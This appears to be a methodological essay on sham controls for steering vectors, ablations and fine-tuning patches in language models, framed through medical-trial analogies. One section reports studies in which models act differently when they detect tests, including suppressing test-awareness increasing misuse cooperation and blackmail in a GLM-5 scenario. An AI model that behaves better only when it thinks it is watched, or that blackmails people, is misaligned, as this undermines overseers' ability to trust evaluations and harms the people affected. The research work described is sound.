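In the extreme case, every pair differs by exactly the same vector d, so the real vector is also d. With four pairs, the coin might come up heads, heads, tails, heads. The shuffled vector is then (d + d − d + d)/4, or d/2. It points the same way as d, so when the researcher rescales it to the matched dose, it becomes d again. With three tails and one head, it becomes −d. With many pairs, about half of the shams would be identical to the real vector, so its p-value would be about one half and it would fail the test even though the contrast is perfectly clean.

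Real pairs vary more than this, and the same reasoning gives the size of the resemblance. Let u be the real vector scaled to length one. After n coin flips, the part of the shuffled vector along u is typically rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over pairs. The length of the whole shuffled vector is about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. Dividing one by the other gives the typical cosine, and √n cancels:

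A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

So collecting more pairs doesn't necessarily make the sham cleaner. For the Qwen vector, A is 0.61, and the measured standard deviation of the cosines was 0.58, against 0.014 for random vectors. Luo and colleagues simulated shuffled vectors for 21 combinations of behaviour, model and layer, all from two related Qwen series, and found standard deviations from 0.44 to 0.92.

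A shuffled sham is thus like a placebo that contains a random amount of the drug, sometimes with its effect reversed. The p-value can still be valid, but only as a test of whether the true labels do better than random labels that often preserve much of the same direction. Even that test assumes that, if the labels meant nothing, either reply in a pair could equally well have been the positive one. In the pairs used to build this vector, every positive reply begins with "No" and every negative reply with "Yes", so the vector may partly encode the word "No".

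Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the cosines of the shams along with the p-value. Both can be computed from the stored activations without running the model again.

### What a failed comparison means

The confidence interval in ORBITA left room for a useful benefit, and ORBITA-2 found one. The Qwen result leaves room too.

The protocol required the vector to beat the shams on its worst items as well as on average. It compared the seventh-lowest effect among the 128 items, which was −1.50 for the real vector, meaning that seven items moved at least that far in the wrong direction. The vector failed this test against all three kinds of sham. The concern behind the test is reasonable, since a fix that helps on average but does harm on some questions may not be worth having. But the test favors shams that have little effect, because they also do little harm on their worst items.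 Luo and colleagues also didn't establish how often a good vector would pass. Since the protocol required success on both measures against every kind of sham, failing one weak test was enough to fail overall.

The researchers did check the test of average effects, using vectors built to have a known cosine to g, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Each vector mixed g with a direction at right angles to it. To pass this check, a vector had to beat 95 per cent of the shams in each of three sets of 100. A vector with a cosine of 0.20 passed, but one with a cosine of 0.15, which moved the score by 3.94, did not. The real vector's cosine was 0.154, so the check would have missed a vector about as closely aligned with g as the real one.

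FDA's guidance on control groups uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. To find out whether any vector could pass their full protocol, Luo and colleagues tested positive controls, which are vectors that ought to succeed. One was meant to make a model continue English text in French, and another, a harder case, to make text less toxic. They ran both on Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 512 items and 999 shams of each kind. They also changed the shuffling to reverse exactly eight pairs in every block of 16. This cancels whatever all the pairs have in common, which independent coin flips don't do.

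The French vector passed on both models, and the detoxifying vector passed on DeepSeek but not on Qwen. So a vector can pass the protocol, at least when its effect is as plain as switching languages. But the three passes are fragile, because none held in a sensitivity analysis that let the odds used in shuffling the labels differ from even by a factor of 1.1.

The evidence suggests that the direction of the vector against agreeing with users matters, since the vector does better than random directions at the same KL. The comparison with shuffled vectors doesn't settle whether the labels gave it anything special. Other tests are needed to find out whether the model becomes more truthful.

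### Hiding a test from the model

The choice of sham matters for safety testing. Developers test whether a model will do harmful things, but models often detect the test and may behave better because of it. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, Anthropic describes trying to measure this effect by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested.

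The researchers built four vectors for this. One came from the difference between a sentence describing the assistant as an AI undergoing testing and one describing it as an AI having a conversation. They subtracted each vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the average size of the middle layer's activations. This was roughly the largest scale they could use before odd outputs became noticeable. The card calls the controls "random vectors", but they were unrelated contrasts, including the pair about the train.

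Automated audits put the model through many scenarios and scored its behaviour. In these audits, the vector for testing versus conversation made the model mention less often that it might be in a test. It also moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the system prompt. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects.

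This is some evidence that the direction matters. It would be stronger with more shams, because Anthropic used only "several", and the one vector that stood out was the best of four. No sham can exclude a rival explanation suggested by Anthropic, which is that considering whether a request is a test may simply be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing that representation would make the model easier to misuse even if it behaves just as well in real use as in tests.

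The same vectors had almost no effect on misalignment in three scenarios where the model acts as an agent, including one that gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Misalignment stayed near zero in every condition. This is limited reassurance because steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic looked for awareness that the model didn't mention, using an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words. In the blackmail scenario, steering reduced this unspoken awareness but left it fairly high.

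Staff at the UK AI Security Institute then repeated the method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, using the blackmail scenario. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Smith's AI-generated summary of the team's LessWrong post, reports results that pose a problem for Anthropic's approach. One control vector, derived from the difference between placing a book on the bottom shelf and placing it on the top shelf, changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector meant to suppress awareness of testing. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, whereas a model steered towards the top shelf did not blackmail and often stated that it was in an evaluation.

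Laboratories seem to need more unrelated vectors as a baseline, although Smith advises relying on them less. A sham that changes behaviour is still a valid control, as in ORBITA, where patients exercised 11.8 seconds longer after the sham procedure. It shows how large an effect can get without the intended ingredient. Laboratories would be wrong to try one or two unrelated vectors and assume that the rest are equally weak or equally strong.

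The bookshelf vector may also contain part of the real treatment. It changed how often GLM-5 mentioned being tested, as the real vectors were meant to do, so its direction may overlap with theirs. On Qwen, shams with a cosine of only 0.3 to the real vector had 73 per cent of its effect. Measuring the cosine between the bookshelf vector and the evaluation vectors would help to show whether disturbing the model in any direction has a large effect or the bookshelf vector is a weaker version of the real treatment.

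The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic found weak control effects in its broad audits, while the GLM-5 result concerns blackmail. Opus 4.6's blackmail rate stayed near zero whichever vector was used, so the blackmail test couldn't show much difference between sham and real vectors on that model. According to Smith, the UK team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably detect real changes in behaviour that occur because the model is aware of being tested, but wants more work done before anyone relies on them.

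### When random vectors look inert

Some studies find that random vectors have little effect. A commenter on the LessWrong post *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* compared the post's vector with a random one at the same nominal strength. The post's vector moved four of six trait scores, such as agreeableness and power-seeking, by 9 to 16 points, while the random vector left all six within 5 points of the unsteered model's scores. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues also detected no gain from a random vector in their role experiment.

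Part of the disagreement comes down to strength. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-3.1 while it wrote stories. Their vector was meant to change the share of events that alter relationships between characters. The sham was a single random vector at right angles to it, and they generated 100 stories per condition at each strength. The differences from unsteered stories, in percentage points, were:

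| Strength | Random vector | Real vector added | Real vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.6 | +2.4 | +1.1 |
| 2 | −1.9 | +1.6 | −2.4 |
| 4 | −2.8 | +5.9 | −5.6 |
| 8 | −3.1 | +3.6 | −13.7 |
| 16 | −6.6 | +17.1 | −24.4 |
| 32 | −7.8 | +26.1 | −32.7 |

The random vector appeared inert at strengths up to 4, but at 16 and 32 it clearly lowered the share of social events, by about a quarter as much as subtracting the real vector did. With only one random vector, we can't know whether others would also have lowered the share, raised it or left it unchanged.

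A sham that makes results worse also makes the treatment look better than it is, so a test needs an untreated arm as well. At strength 8, the share was 6.7 points higher with the real vector than with the sham, a statistically significant difference. It was only 3.6 points higher than with no steering, a difference that chance could easily explain. Almost half of the 6.7-point gap arose because the sham lowered the share.

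Averaging can hide the effects of random vectors too. If five of them raise a score by 8 points and five lower it by 8, their average effect is zero, yet each one changes the model as much as an effective steering vector might. The bookshelf vector would also look harmless if we averaged its effects in the two directions. The signed average shows whether disturbance in general favours one outcome. Judging whether a particular vector stands out requires the spread of the individual effects, which the rank p-value uses.

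A sham vector's measured effect also depends on how the answers are scored. Suppose the logit for agreeing with the user exceeds the logit for correcting them by 6, and a random vector narrows the gap by 1.12, the average that Luo and colleagues found. The probability of a correction rises from 0.25 to 0.75 per cent. The change in logits is a quarter of the real vector's effect, but the model's preferred answer stays the same, so a researcher who counts corrections will record no effect. If the gap starts at 0.5, the same change in logits reverses the preferred answer.

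Some outcomes are also much harder to produce by chance. A random vector can change a model's choice between two options that were almost equally likely, but it is far less likely to make the model answer coherently and fully in character as a mergers lawyer, as the role experiment required.

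## What is a fair sham for an ablation or a fine-tuning patch?

A sham for a steering vector is another vector. A sham for an ablation has to remove a different component, and a sham for a fine-tuning patch is a patch trained on different data. These two shams are harder to match to the real intervention than a sham vector is, because some components affect the model far more than others and few training sets are neutral.

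### What removal does to a model

Many ablations target neurons. A neuron computes one number, a, from the residual stream, and its layer adds a fixed vector w, multiplied by a, to the stream. Zero ablation sets a to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts.

Suppose a neuron's value averages 10 and moves between 9 and 11 depending on whether the user's claim is true. On a prompt where it equals 11, zero ablation changes the residual stream by

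−11w = −10w − 1w

The −10w term removes a constant that the neuron adds on every prompt, and later layers learned to work with that constant in place. Only the −1w term removes information about the claim, and mean ablation removes that term alone. If the model stops correcting users after zero ablation but not after mean ablation, the missing constant is the more likely cause. But mean ablation isn't always gentler. If a neuron's value is always either 0 or 20, mean ablation sets it to 10, which later layers never normally receive and which can disturb them too.

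An ablation can also do too little. People who donate a kidney usually stay healthy because the other one takes over, which doesn't show that kidneys are useless. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe what may be a similar case in Google's open-weight Gemma 4 E2B. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the model sometimes got stuck in a loop. In one run it named most of the first 47 correctly, then wrote "Volans" for all the rest. Zeroing the three neurons most strongly linked to these loops reduced the number of looping runs from 13 out of 128 to 4. The remaining four got stuck on different constellations, possibly because other neurons in the same layer kept the loop going.

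Reversing the sign of a single neuron, so that it pushed against the loop, eliminated all 13 loops. But with new random seeds and mostly reworded prompts, the same edit only reduced loops from 6 to 4 in 96 runs. It stopped five of the original loops and caused three new ones.

Because of compensation, an ablation that does no better than its sham doesn't prove that the component plays no part in the behaviour.

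### Matching the neurons, then the search

The easiest sham removes the same number of neurons as the real ablation but chooses them at random. Many neurons barely respond to a given prompt, so this sham may change almost nothing. A matched sham removes neurons that are in the same layers as those in the real ablation and about equally active.

Matching does not control for how the neurons were selected. A researcher who ranks hundreds of thousands of neurons and keeps the top few has picked ones that are unusual in several ways, some unrelated to the target behaviour. For a stronger sham, the researcher repeats the whole selection procedure on irrelevant data, such as the same examples with shuffled labels, and removes the top-ranked neurons.

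Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, compared these shams on a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The selection procedure picked 256 neurons that respond to frightening scenes. Zeroing them lowered the share of frightening images that the model labelled correctly by 12.9 percentage points, or nine images out of 70, and left the other emotions almost unchanged. Zhou drew 20 shams of each kind:

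| Sham | Top of the 95% range of sham effects |
|---|---|
| Same number of neurons | 1.4 points |
| Same number in each layer | 2.2 points |
| Same layers, activity within 10% | 2.2 points |
| Selection rerun on shuffled labels | 5.0 points |

The real neurons had a larger effect than any sham, so the rank p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, for each kind of sham. Shams made by rerunning the selection had a wider range of effects than matched shams, so a sham that skips the selection may be too easy to beat.

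Even a clear win applies only to the outcome tested. Zhou wanted to make the model more likely to flag earthquake-damaged buildings as unsafe, but zeroing the same neurons changed the number of unsafe buildings it caught by one out of 37.

### Five random edits for each model

Lazaridis and colleagues tested edits on four Gemma 4 models. They reversed one neuron and amplified another in E2B, and zeroed three neurons in E4B and 1,062 in the 31-billion-parameter model. The 26-billion-parameter model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and they switched off three of these. They also tested five shams on each model, applying the same operation to the same number of randomly chosen units in the same layers. The table shows how many of 48 runs ended in a loop, with step-by-step thinking on or off.

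| Model, thinking | Unmodified | Selected edit | Random edits: average (range) | Random edits at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, on | 0 | 1 | 0.6 (0–2) | 4 of 5 |
| E2B, off | 6 | 0 | 4.0 (3–5) | 0 of 5 |
| E4B, on | 9 | 2 | 6.4 (4–8) | 0 of 5 |
| E4B, off | 9 | 0 | 8.2 (7–10) | 0 of 5 |
| 26B, on | 5 | 2 | 2.4 (1–4) | 2 of 5 |
| 26B, off | 4 | 4 | 3.2 (2–5) | 4 of 5 |
| 31B, on | 13 | 3 | 8.4 (5–11) | 0 of 5 |
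| 31B, off | 0 | 0 | 0.2 (0–1) | 4 of 5 |

In the 26B model with thinking on, the selected edit reduced loops from 5 to 2, but switching off three random experts reduced them to 2.4 on average. Without the sham, the drop to 2 would have looked like a fix. Over all eight rows, loops fell from 46 to 12 with the selected edits and to 33.4 with the random ones. The reduction with random edits was more than a third as large as with the selected ones, though chance may explain some of it.

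The selected edit beat all five shams in four of the eight rows. If it were no different from a random edit, we would expect that in about one row in six, or 1.3 of the eight. The rows aren't independent, because each edit appears in two of them. The evidence is good for E4B and for the 31B model with thinking on, but weak for the 26B model.

Two of the rows where random edits did as well as the selected edit don't count against it. E2B with thinking on and the 31B model with thinking off never looped even without an edit, so no edit could help. The first ORBITA trial may have had a similar problem, with little room for patients to improve.

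Shams can also show whether a harm is specific to the real edit. With thinking on, the unmodified E2B finished its answer in 44 of 48 runs. It finished in about 42 with random edits of the same size, but in only 33 with the selected edit. The drop to 33 therefore came from the particular edit and not just from its size.

These shams matched layer, operation and number of neurons, but not activity or the search. That matters because the ranking of neurons was unstable. When Lazaridis and colleagues ranked neurons separately on different loops from the same prompt, the top-100 lists overlapped by only 0.10 in E4B, on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure may partly pick out neurons that are influential in general. Ranking neurons on loop-free text and zeroing the top ones would test this.

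### Discarding fragile cases

Sometimes a model is so finely balanced that almost any ablation changes what it does next. *Prune to Probe* (Qi and Jiang, 2026) has a rule for excluding such cases. The paper studies when a reasoning model that has stated an answer can safely stop thinking. Its method briefly zeroes 256 neurons linked to continuing and measures the stop margin, which is the logit of the token that ends the reasoning minus the highest logit of any other token. It then repeats this with two random sets of neurons, matched by layer and number.

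Let h_B be the margin with no ablation, h_T the margin with the targeted one, and h_R1 and h_R2 the margins with the random ones. The rule uses two quantities:

c = h_T − max(h_R1, h_R2)

d = max(|h_R1 − h_B|, |h_R2 − h_B|)

The model stops early only if c is at least 6 and d is at most 0.75. If h_B is −8, the random ablations give −7.6 and −8.3, and the targeted one gives 0.5, then c is 8.1 and d is 0.4, so the model stops. If the random ablations instead give −3 and −5 and the targeted one gives 5.1, the advantage c is still 8.1, but d is 5. The model does not stop early in this case because a random ablation alone moved the margin too far.

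The limit on d also prevents a harmful sham from making the treatment look better than it is, as the random vector did in the story-writing experiment. Here the shams can't fall more than 0.75 below h_B, so a c of 6 means the targeted ablation raised the margin by at least 5.25 over no ablation.

Some drug trials use a similar step called a placebo run-in, in which everyone first takes a placebo and those who improve on it leave before randomisation. In both settings, the result applies only to the cases that remain, so researchers need to report how many they discarded.

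On 256 new maths problems, each run twice with an 8-billion-parameter model, the rule allowed 86 early stops, all with correct answers. It did less well on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In one test, three early stops kept a wrong answer that the model would have corrected, although the random ablations had moved the margin by at most 0.56. Qi and Jiang then tightened the limit on d to 0.4375, and all 54 early stops on another 256 problems were correct. The limit screens out cases where the comparison means little, but passing it doesn't show that stopping is wise. In a multiple-choice test, c was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

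Random edits also served as the control when Qi and Jiang tried to shorten the model's reasoning permanently by changing which individual weights it keeps. The first test, on 128 prompts, saved 173 tokens per prompt. A repeat on 512 prompts saved 18, with an interval from −61 to 98, and did no better than a random change of the same kind. A component that clearly matters at one point in an answer can do something else later in it.

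### A sham that disturbs less

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) used ablation to make Minerva-7B reject falsehoods, much like the researcher in the running example. This Italian and English model often fails to correct a false assumption when the question is about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" They took 25 prompts on which the model went along with a falsehood even though its activations contained a trace of the true answer. For each prompt, they computed the direction tied to the false word and projected it out of the residual stream across a band of later layers. The shams removed other directions in the same way.

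| Direction removed | Answers that changed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| False word | 22 of 25 | 11 |
| Random | 7 of 25 | 0 |
| Unrelated word | 3 of 25 | 0 |
| True word | 12 of 25 | 0 |

Two people marked the answers from the first two rows, shuffled together, without knowing which direction the researchers had removed. They agreed on whether the model had corrected the falsehood in 84 per cent of the false-word answers. An automatic check that tends to overcount corrections found none in the last two rows. Blinding was probably imperfect, because 18 of the 25 answers in the random arm were identical to the originals.

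The real ablation did better than the random one on 11 prompts and worse on none. If the choice of direction made no difference, each of the 11 would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 11 going the same way would be 2/2¹¹, or about 0.001.

That calculation leaves out the unequal disturbance. Removing the false word's direction changed three times as many answers as removing a random direction. Davide and Collovà reply that removing the true word's direction disturbed the model by a comparable amount and corrected nothing. But it changed only 12 answers, compared with 22 for the false word's direction. It is also an unfair sham, because it could hardly have corrected an answer while suppressing the word that a correct answer needs. On prompts that the model normally answers correctly, it eliminated the truth from 99 of 116 answers.

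The other two shams are fairer. Among the answers that changed, 11 of 22 in the real arm were corrections, compared with none of 10 in the random and unrelated-word arms combined. If the 11 corrections had fallen at random among those 32 answers, all of them would have landed in the real arm only about once in 180 times. General disturbance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the sample is small and the same prompts appear in every arm. A better-matched sham would remove the directions of several unrelated words at once, enough to change about 22 answers.

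### Placebo training

Any further training can change a model's style, answer length and habits, whatever the examples teach. To make a placebo patch, researchers train the same starting model with the same settings and amount of data, but on harmless examples.

The same logic applies to a fine-tune meant to do harm. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, then gave it 93 prompts that described urgent symptoms. The placebo was the same model trained in the same way on correct medical advice.

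| Model | Recommends urgent care | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 29.0% | – |
| Trained on bad advice | 10.8% | −18.3 (−29.0 to −8.6) |
| Placebo | 36.6% | +7.5 (−4.3 to 18.3) |

The bad-advice model was 25.8 points below the placebo, with an interval from 14.0 to 37.6, so medical training as such doesn't explain the drop. The intervals reflect the choice of prompts, not variation between training runs. However, three runs on the bad advice ended between 8.6 and 10.8 per cent, so chance in training probably matters little here.

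The −25.8 points may still overstate the harm. Correct medical advice can teach a model to recommend urgent care more often, so the placebo may itself shift the model in the opposite direction. The comparison measures the difference between training on good advice and training on bad advice. Measuring the effect of bad advice relative to neutral training would require a placebo with no medical content.

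In another experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, Ciaperoni and colleagues used such a placebo, trained on creative writing. When they added "but it's probably something serious" to each urgent prompt, the unmodified model recommended urgent care significantly more often. The bad-advice model's rate rose only from 2.2 to 3.2 per cent, but the creative-writing model showed no significant increase either. The difference between the two models' changes was −3.2 points, with an interval from −12.9 to 7.5, so the experiment doesn't show that bad advice in particular made the model insensitive to warnings.

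Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that the lost sensitivity isn't specific to the medical training. The data support only the weaker claim that nobody has shown it to be specific, because an interval that reaches −12.9 is compatible with a real difference.

For the patch against false claims, ordinary questions and answers on the same topics, at the same length, would be a safer placebo than conversations where the user says something true and the assistant agrees. Training on those conversations could teach the model to agree more, which would make the real patch look better than it is.

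### Noise and shuffled facts

Editing facts one after another raises the same problem on a larger scale. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B and then tested it on 174 facts that the edits hadn't touched. Each test gave the model a passage and measured the log odds of the passage's answer against a competing one. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, these log odds varied widely from fact to fact in the unedited model. After editing, they varied less, and the model became worse at judging which documents to believe.

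Anand measured the damage as the increase in the model's error rate, averaged over the range from answering only its surest cases to answering all of them. The first sham added random noise of the same size as the edits to the same layers.

| After 1,000 edits | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | Spread of log odds, relative to before | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-matched noise | 62.5% | 0.98 | 0.005 |
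| Gentle low-rank training | 62.75% | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT, a direct-editing method | 60.5% | 0.62 | 0.102 |

Noise of equal size may be a weaker dose, so Anand also applied noise at five severities. The results give a curve showing how much harm to expect at a given level of general damage. The most severe noise cut the MMLU score from 62.75 to 37.25 per cent and raised the error by 0.088. MEMIT did slightly more harm but lowered the MMLU score by only about 2 points, so general damage doesn't explain its effect.

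The case is less clear for the gentle training, which left the MMLU score unchanged but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 9.8 to 29.0. The most severe noise raised perplexity to 26.0. The training did about 20 times as much harm as noise at the same MMLU score, but about 1.2 times as much as noise at similar perplexity. Researchers who match a sham on damage need to say which measure they used and why.

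The third sham used the same editing procedure but shuffled the facts, so that each edit taught the model the answer to a different question. This tests whether the content of the edits matters or only the editing process. With 100 edits, a more aggressive form of low-rank training had shrunk the spread of log odds by about half. The shuffled edits reproduced all of this shrinkage (the two ratios were 0.45 and 0.49), so Anand attributed the finding to fine-tuning in general and moved it out of the main results. Comparing against noise would not have revealed this, because adding noise involves no training.

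### When the sham breaks

With 1,000 edits, the shuffled sham was no longer informative, because forcing that many mismatched answers into the weights destroyed the model. Size-matched noise failed similarly on Mistral-7B, where aggressive training reduced the model to chance accuracy on MMLU and noise that large broke it too. Two broken models can score alike for reasons unrelated to the edits.

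A sham edit that wrecks the model can mislead in either direction. If the test requires a correct answer, such as the name of a painter, the sham fails and makes the real edit look good. But if the model only has to avoid something, such as agreeing with a false claim, gibberish may pass and make the real edit look useless.

Researchers can guard against this by measuring general ability in every arm, on material unrelated to the target behaviour, and by deciding beforehand how much the arms may differ. They should measure perplexity as well as a test score, since the gentle training changed one without the other. If the sham falls outside the limit, they can reduce the number of edits until it falls within it, and restrict their claim to that number of edits.

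Anand's main results are for 1,000 edits, where only the noise shams still worked. They are good evidence that MEMIT does something that random damage doesn't, but they don't show whether the harm comes from the inserted facts or would follow from any 1,000 edits made the same way.

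## Does the measured outcome show the benefit claimed?

An internal intervention that beats a fair sham has changed what the researcher measured. It may not have produced the benefit the researcher wanted, because the measurement is often only a proxy for that benefit. Medical researchers call the proxy a surrogate endpoint and the benefit the target outcome.

### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

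People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress the extra beats would save lives. By March 1989, its investigators had tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. They randomly assigned only those 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo, so the treatment had already succeeded, as judged by heart rhythm, in everyone who entered the comparison.

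In the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on the drugs encainide and flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. The final count, according to Journal Watch (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

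The extra beats did predict death, but a drug's effect on survival includes its effects by every other route, not only those through the surrogate. Since deaths rose, the drugs must have done harm that the early heart recordings didn't show.

Surrogates remain popular because they make trials shorter and smaller. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) cite estimates that 20 to 78 per cent of trials use a surrogate as the primary endpoint, depending on the field and the definition. They warn that shorter, smaller trials provide less evidence about harms, and they encourage researchers to record the target outcome too.

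### Four ways to measure a correction

For the vector against false claims, the target outcome is that users who are wrong get accurate corrections and users who are right don't get contradicted, but researchers usually choose an outcome that is easier to measure.

| Measure | What the researcher records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Answer margin | Logit of the correct answer minus logit of the wrong one | The margin grows, but the wrong answer stays ahead |
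| Multiple-choice accuracy | How often the correct answer is ahead | The model picks the right letter, then agrees with the user when it writes freely |
| Free text | Whether a written reply corrects the user | The model corrects the test prompts but not the claims that users make |
| Behaviour in use | What happens in users' own conversations | Hard to observe, and few users report a missed correction |

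Luo and colleagues, whose sham comparison left it unclear whether the labels contributed anything to their vector, also tested vectors of this type on the first three measures. They built a new set of 1,024 test items from FEVER, a public fact-checking dataset, and ran the tests on Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Gemma-3-27B.

By the criteria set beforehand, the effect on the margin carried over to the new items only in Qwen. The margin rose by 0.37 in Qwen, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 1.4, and fell by 0.13 in Gemma. Accuracy didn't improve reliably in any of the three models.

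In Qwen, few items seem to have been close enough for a rise of 0.37 to change the answer. The exact p-values for Qwen's accuracy were 0.6875 and 0.8125, the values a test of changed answers gives when only four or five answers change.

### The same fact, with the user right

If the user in the test is always wrong, a model that contradicts everybody gets full marks on all of these measures.

Luo and colleagues checked for this with 64 facts from OpenBookQA, which contains elementary science questions. They wrote two prompts for each fact, one in which the user gets it wrong and a matching one in which the user gets it right. They then ran Qwen and DeepSeek with the existing vectors and used two endpoints for each model. One scored complete answer choices, and the other compared the length-adjusted probabilities of a correct and an incorrect continuation.

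When the user was wrong, the vector raised the score for the correct answer in all four, so a paper that reported only this result would show four successes. When the user was right, the vector lowered that score in three of the four, and those three failed a non-inferiority test that allowed a loss of 0.10.

A little algebra shows why the mirrored prompt changes the conclusion. Suppose the vector pushes the model towards the truth by t and towards contradicting the user by o. With a wrong user, both push towards the correct answer. With a right user, they oppose each other:

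W = t + o

R = t − o

Here W and R are the measured changes with a wrong and a right user. Adding and subtracting the equations gives:

t = (W + R)/2

o = (W − R)/2

Suppose an intervention changes the score by W = +2 when the user is wrong and by R = −1 when the user is right. If W = t + o and R = t − o, where t is the push toward the truth and o is the push to contradict the user, then t is 0.5 and o is 1.5, so three-quarters of the apparent improvement is contradiction. This calculation assumes that the two pushes add up and that the scores have room to move both ways. A researcher who tests only cases where the user is wrong has one equation with two unknowns, and more prompts of the same kind won't fix that.

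Only one combination held up, Qwen's score for complete answers, and even there the number of correct choices didn't increase. When the user was wrong, Qwen chose correctly on 51 of the 64 facts without the vector and 50 with it. When the user was right, it chose correctly on 63 with or without the vector.

### What people found in the replies

Luo and colleagues then had both models answer the mirrored prompts in free text. Three people rated 1,368 replies, including some from shams, without knowing which intervention had produced each one. The table shows how the vector changed the share of replies that stated the correct fact, in percentage points, with the lower 99 per cent confidence bound in brackets.

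| Model | User wrong | User right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.6 (−9.4) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +17.2 (+4.7) | +3.1 (−6.3) |

DeepSeek passed both tests set in advance, because it gained when users were wrong and lost no more than 10 points when they were right. Qwen showed no reliable gain. On 64 facts, 17.2 points is a net gain of 11 replies and 1.6 points is a gain of one.

The answer scores had instead favored Qwen. Its margin carried over to new items, and it was the only model with a score that held up on the mirrored prompts. DeepSeek had failed on the new items, and both of its scores suggested plain contradiction. Anyone choosing between the two by those scores would have picked Qwen, whose replies didn't improve, so a surrogate outcome can miss a real benefit as well as show a false one.

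For DeepSeek's replies, the equations give about 10 points of truth and 7 of contradiction. The split is rough because replies to users who were right may already have been mostly correct, leaving R little room to rise. The evidence is also narrow because Luo and colleagues stopped every reply at 64 tokens. This cut off nearly all of them, so the raters saw only how they began.

### Who scores the replies

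Unlike recording a death in a clinical trial, scoring a model's replies requires interpretation. A scorer has to decide whether an evasive reply counts as a correction, and one who knows which replies were produced with the vector may favour it.

The best evidence on the size of this bias comes from trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcomes. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled three studies of 83 such trials. The odds ratios from unblinded assessors were 0.86 times those from blinded ones (interval 0.81 to 0.92). For example, if the odds ratio for a bad outcome were 0.80 with blinded assessors, it would be about 0.69 with unblinded ones, making the treatment look better.

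Comparisons between different trials are less consistent. As *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* points out, the large MetaBLIND study found no apparent exaggeration, but blinded and unblinded trials may differ in other ways. The type of outcome also seems to matter. In *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a systematic review, the ratio was 1.01 when the analysis mixed objective and subjective outcomes. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, a category that would include whether a reply corrects the user, it was 0.64, though that figure comes from a single study and has a wide interval (0.43 to 0.96).

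### Checking a judge model

Most researchers score with a judge model, which can process far more text than people can. Luo and colleagues used Gemma-3-27B to label 246,528 replies and checked its labels against those of the three human raters.

Their measure was macro-F1. For each category, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's labels in that category that are right) and recall (the share of the category's true members that the judge labels correctly). Macro-F1 averages these values and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. The raters found 1,141 correct replies, 146 false, 34 mixed and 47 that they couldn't resolve. A judge that called every reply correct would agree with them 83 per cent of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.23.

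Luo and colleagues required their judge to score at least 0.80, but it scored 0.562, and only 0.405 on truthfulness. Its F1 was zero for at least one main category, meaning it identified no cases in that category correctly. They therefore used the judge's labels only for description and based their conclusions on the human ratings.

How much a poor judge matters depends on whether it makes the same mistakes in every arm. Let p be the true share of corrections, s the chance that the judge recognises one, and f the chance that it credits a reply that isn't one. The measured share is:

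m = sp + f(1 − p)

If s is 0.9 and f is 0.2 in both arms, a real gain of 20 points is measured as 14. The judge's errors shrink the measured effect but don't create a false one. Now suppose the vector doesn't change the true share of corrections, which is half in both arms, but makes replies blunter, and this raises f to 0.4. The measured share then rises from 55 to 65 per cent, a false gain of 10 points. Researchers should therefore check the judge separately in each arm, since one overall score can hide this problem.

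What the judge is told also affects its labels. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) had six leading models answer prompts that put pressure on them, for instance by telling them to leave ethical concerns out of their reasoning. The same six models then judged the replies. They were not told which model had written each reply, but they were given a note on what the prompt was meant to test. The judges later labelled 216 replies again, once with the note and once without it. Their new labels matched the originals 96.3 per cent of the time with the note and 86.6 per cent without it, a gap of 9.7 points with an interval from 5.5 to 14.4. The gap was 5.6 points for prompts that asked models to reveal their reasoning and 16.7 points for prompts about suppressing concerns, where the categories were hardest to tell apart.

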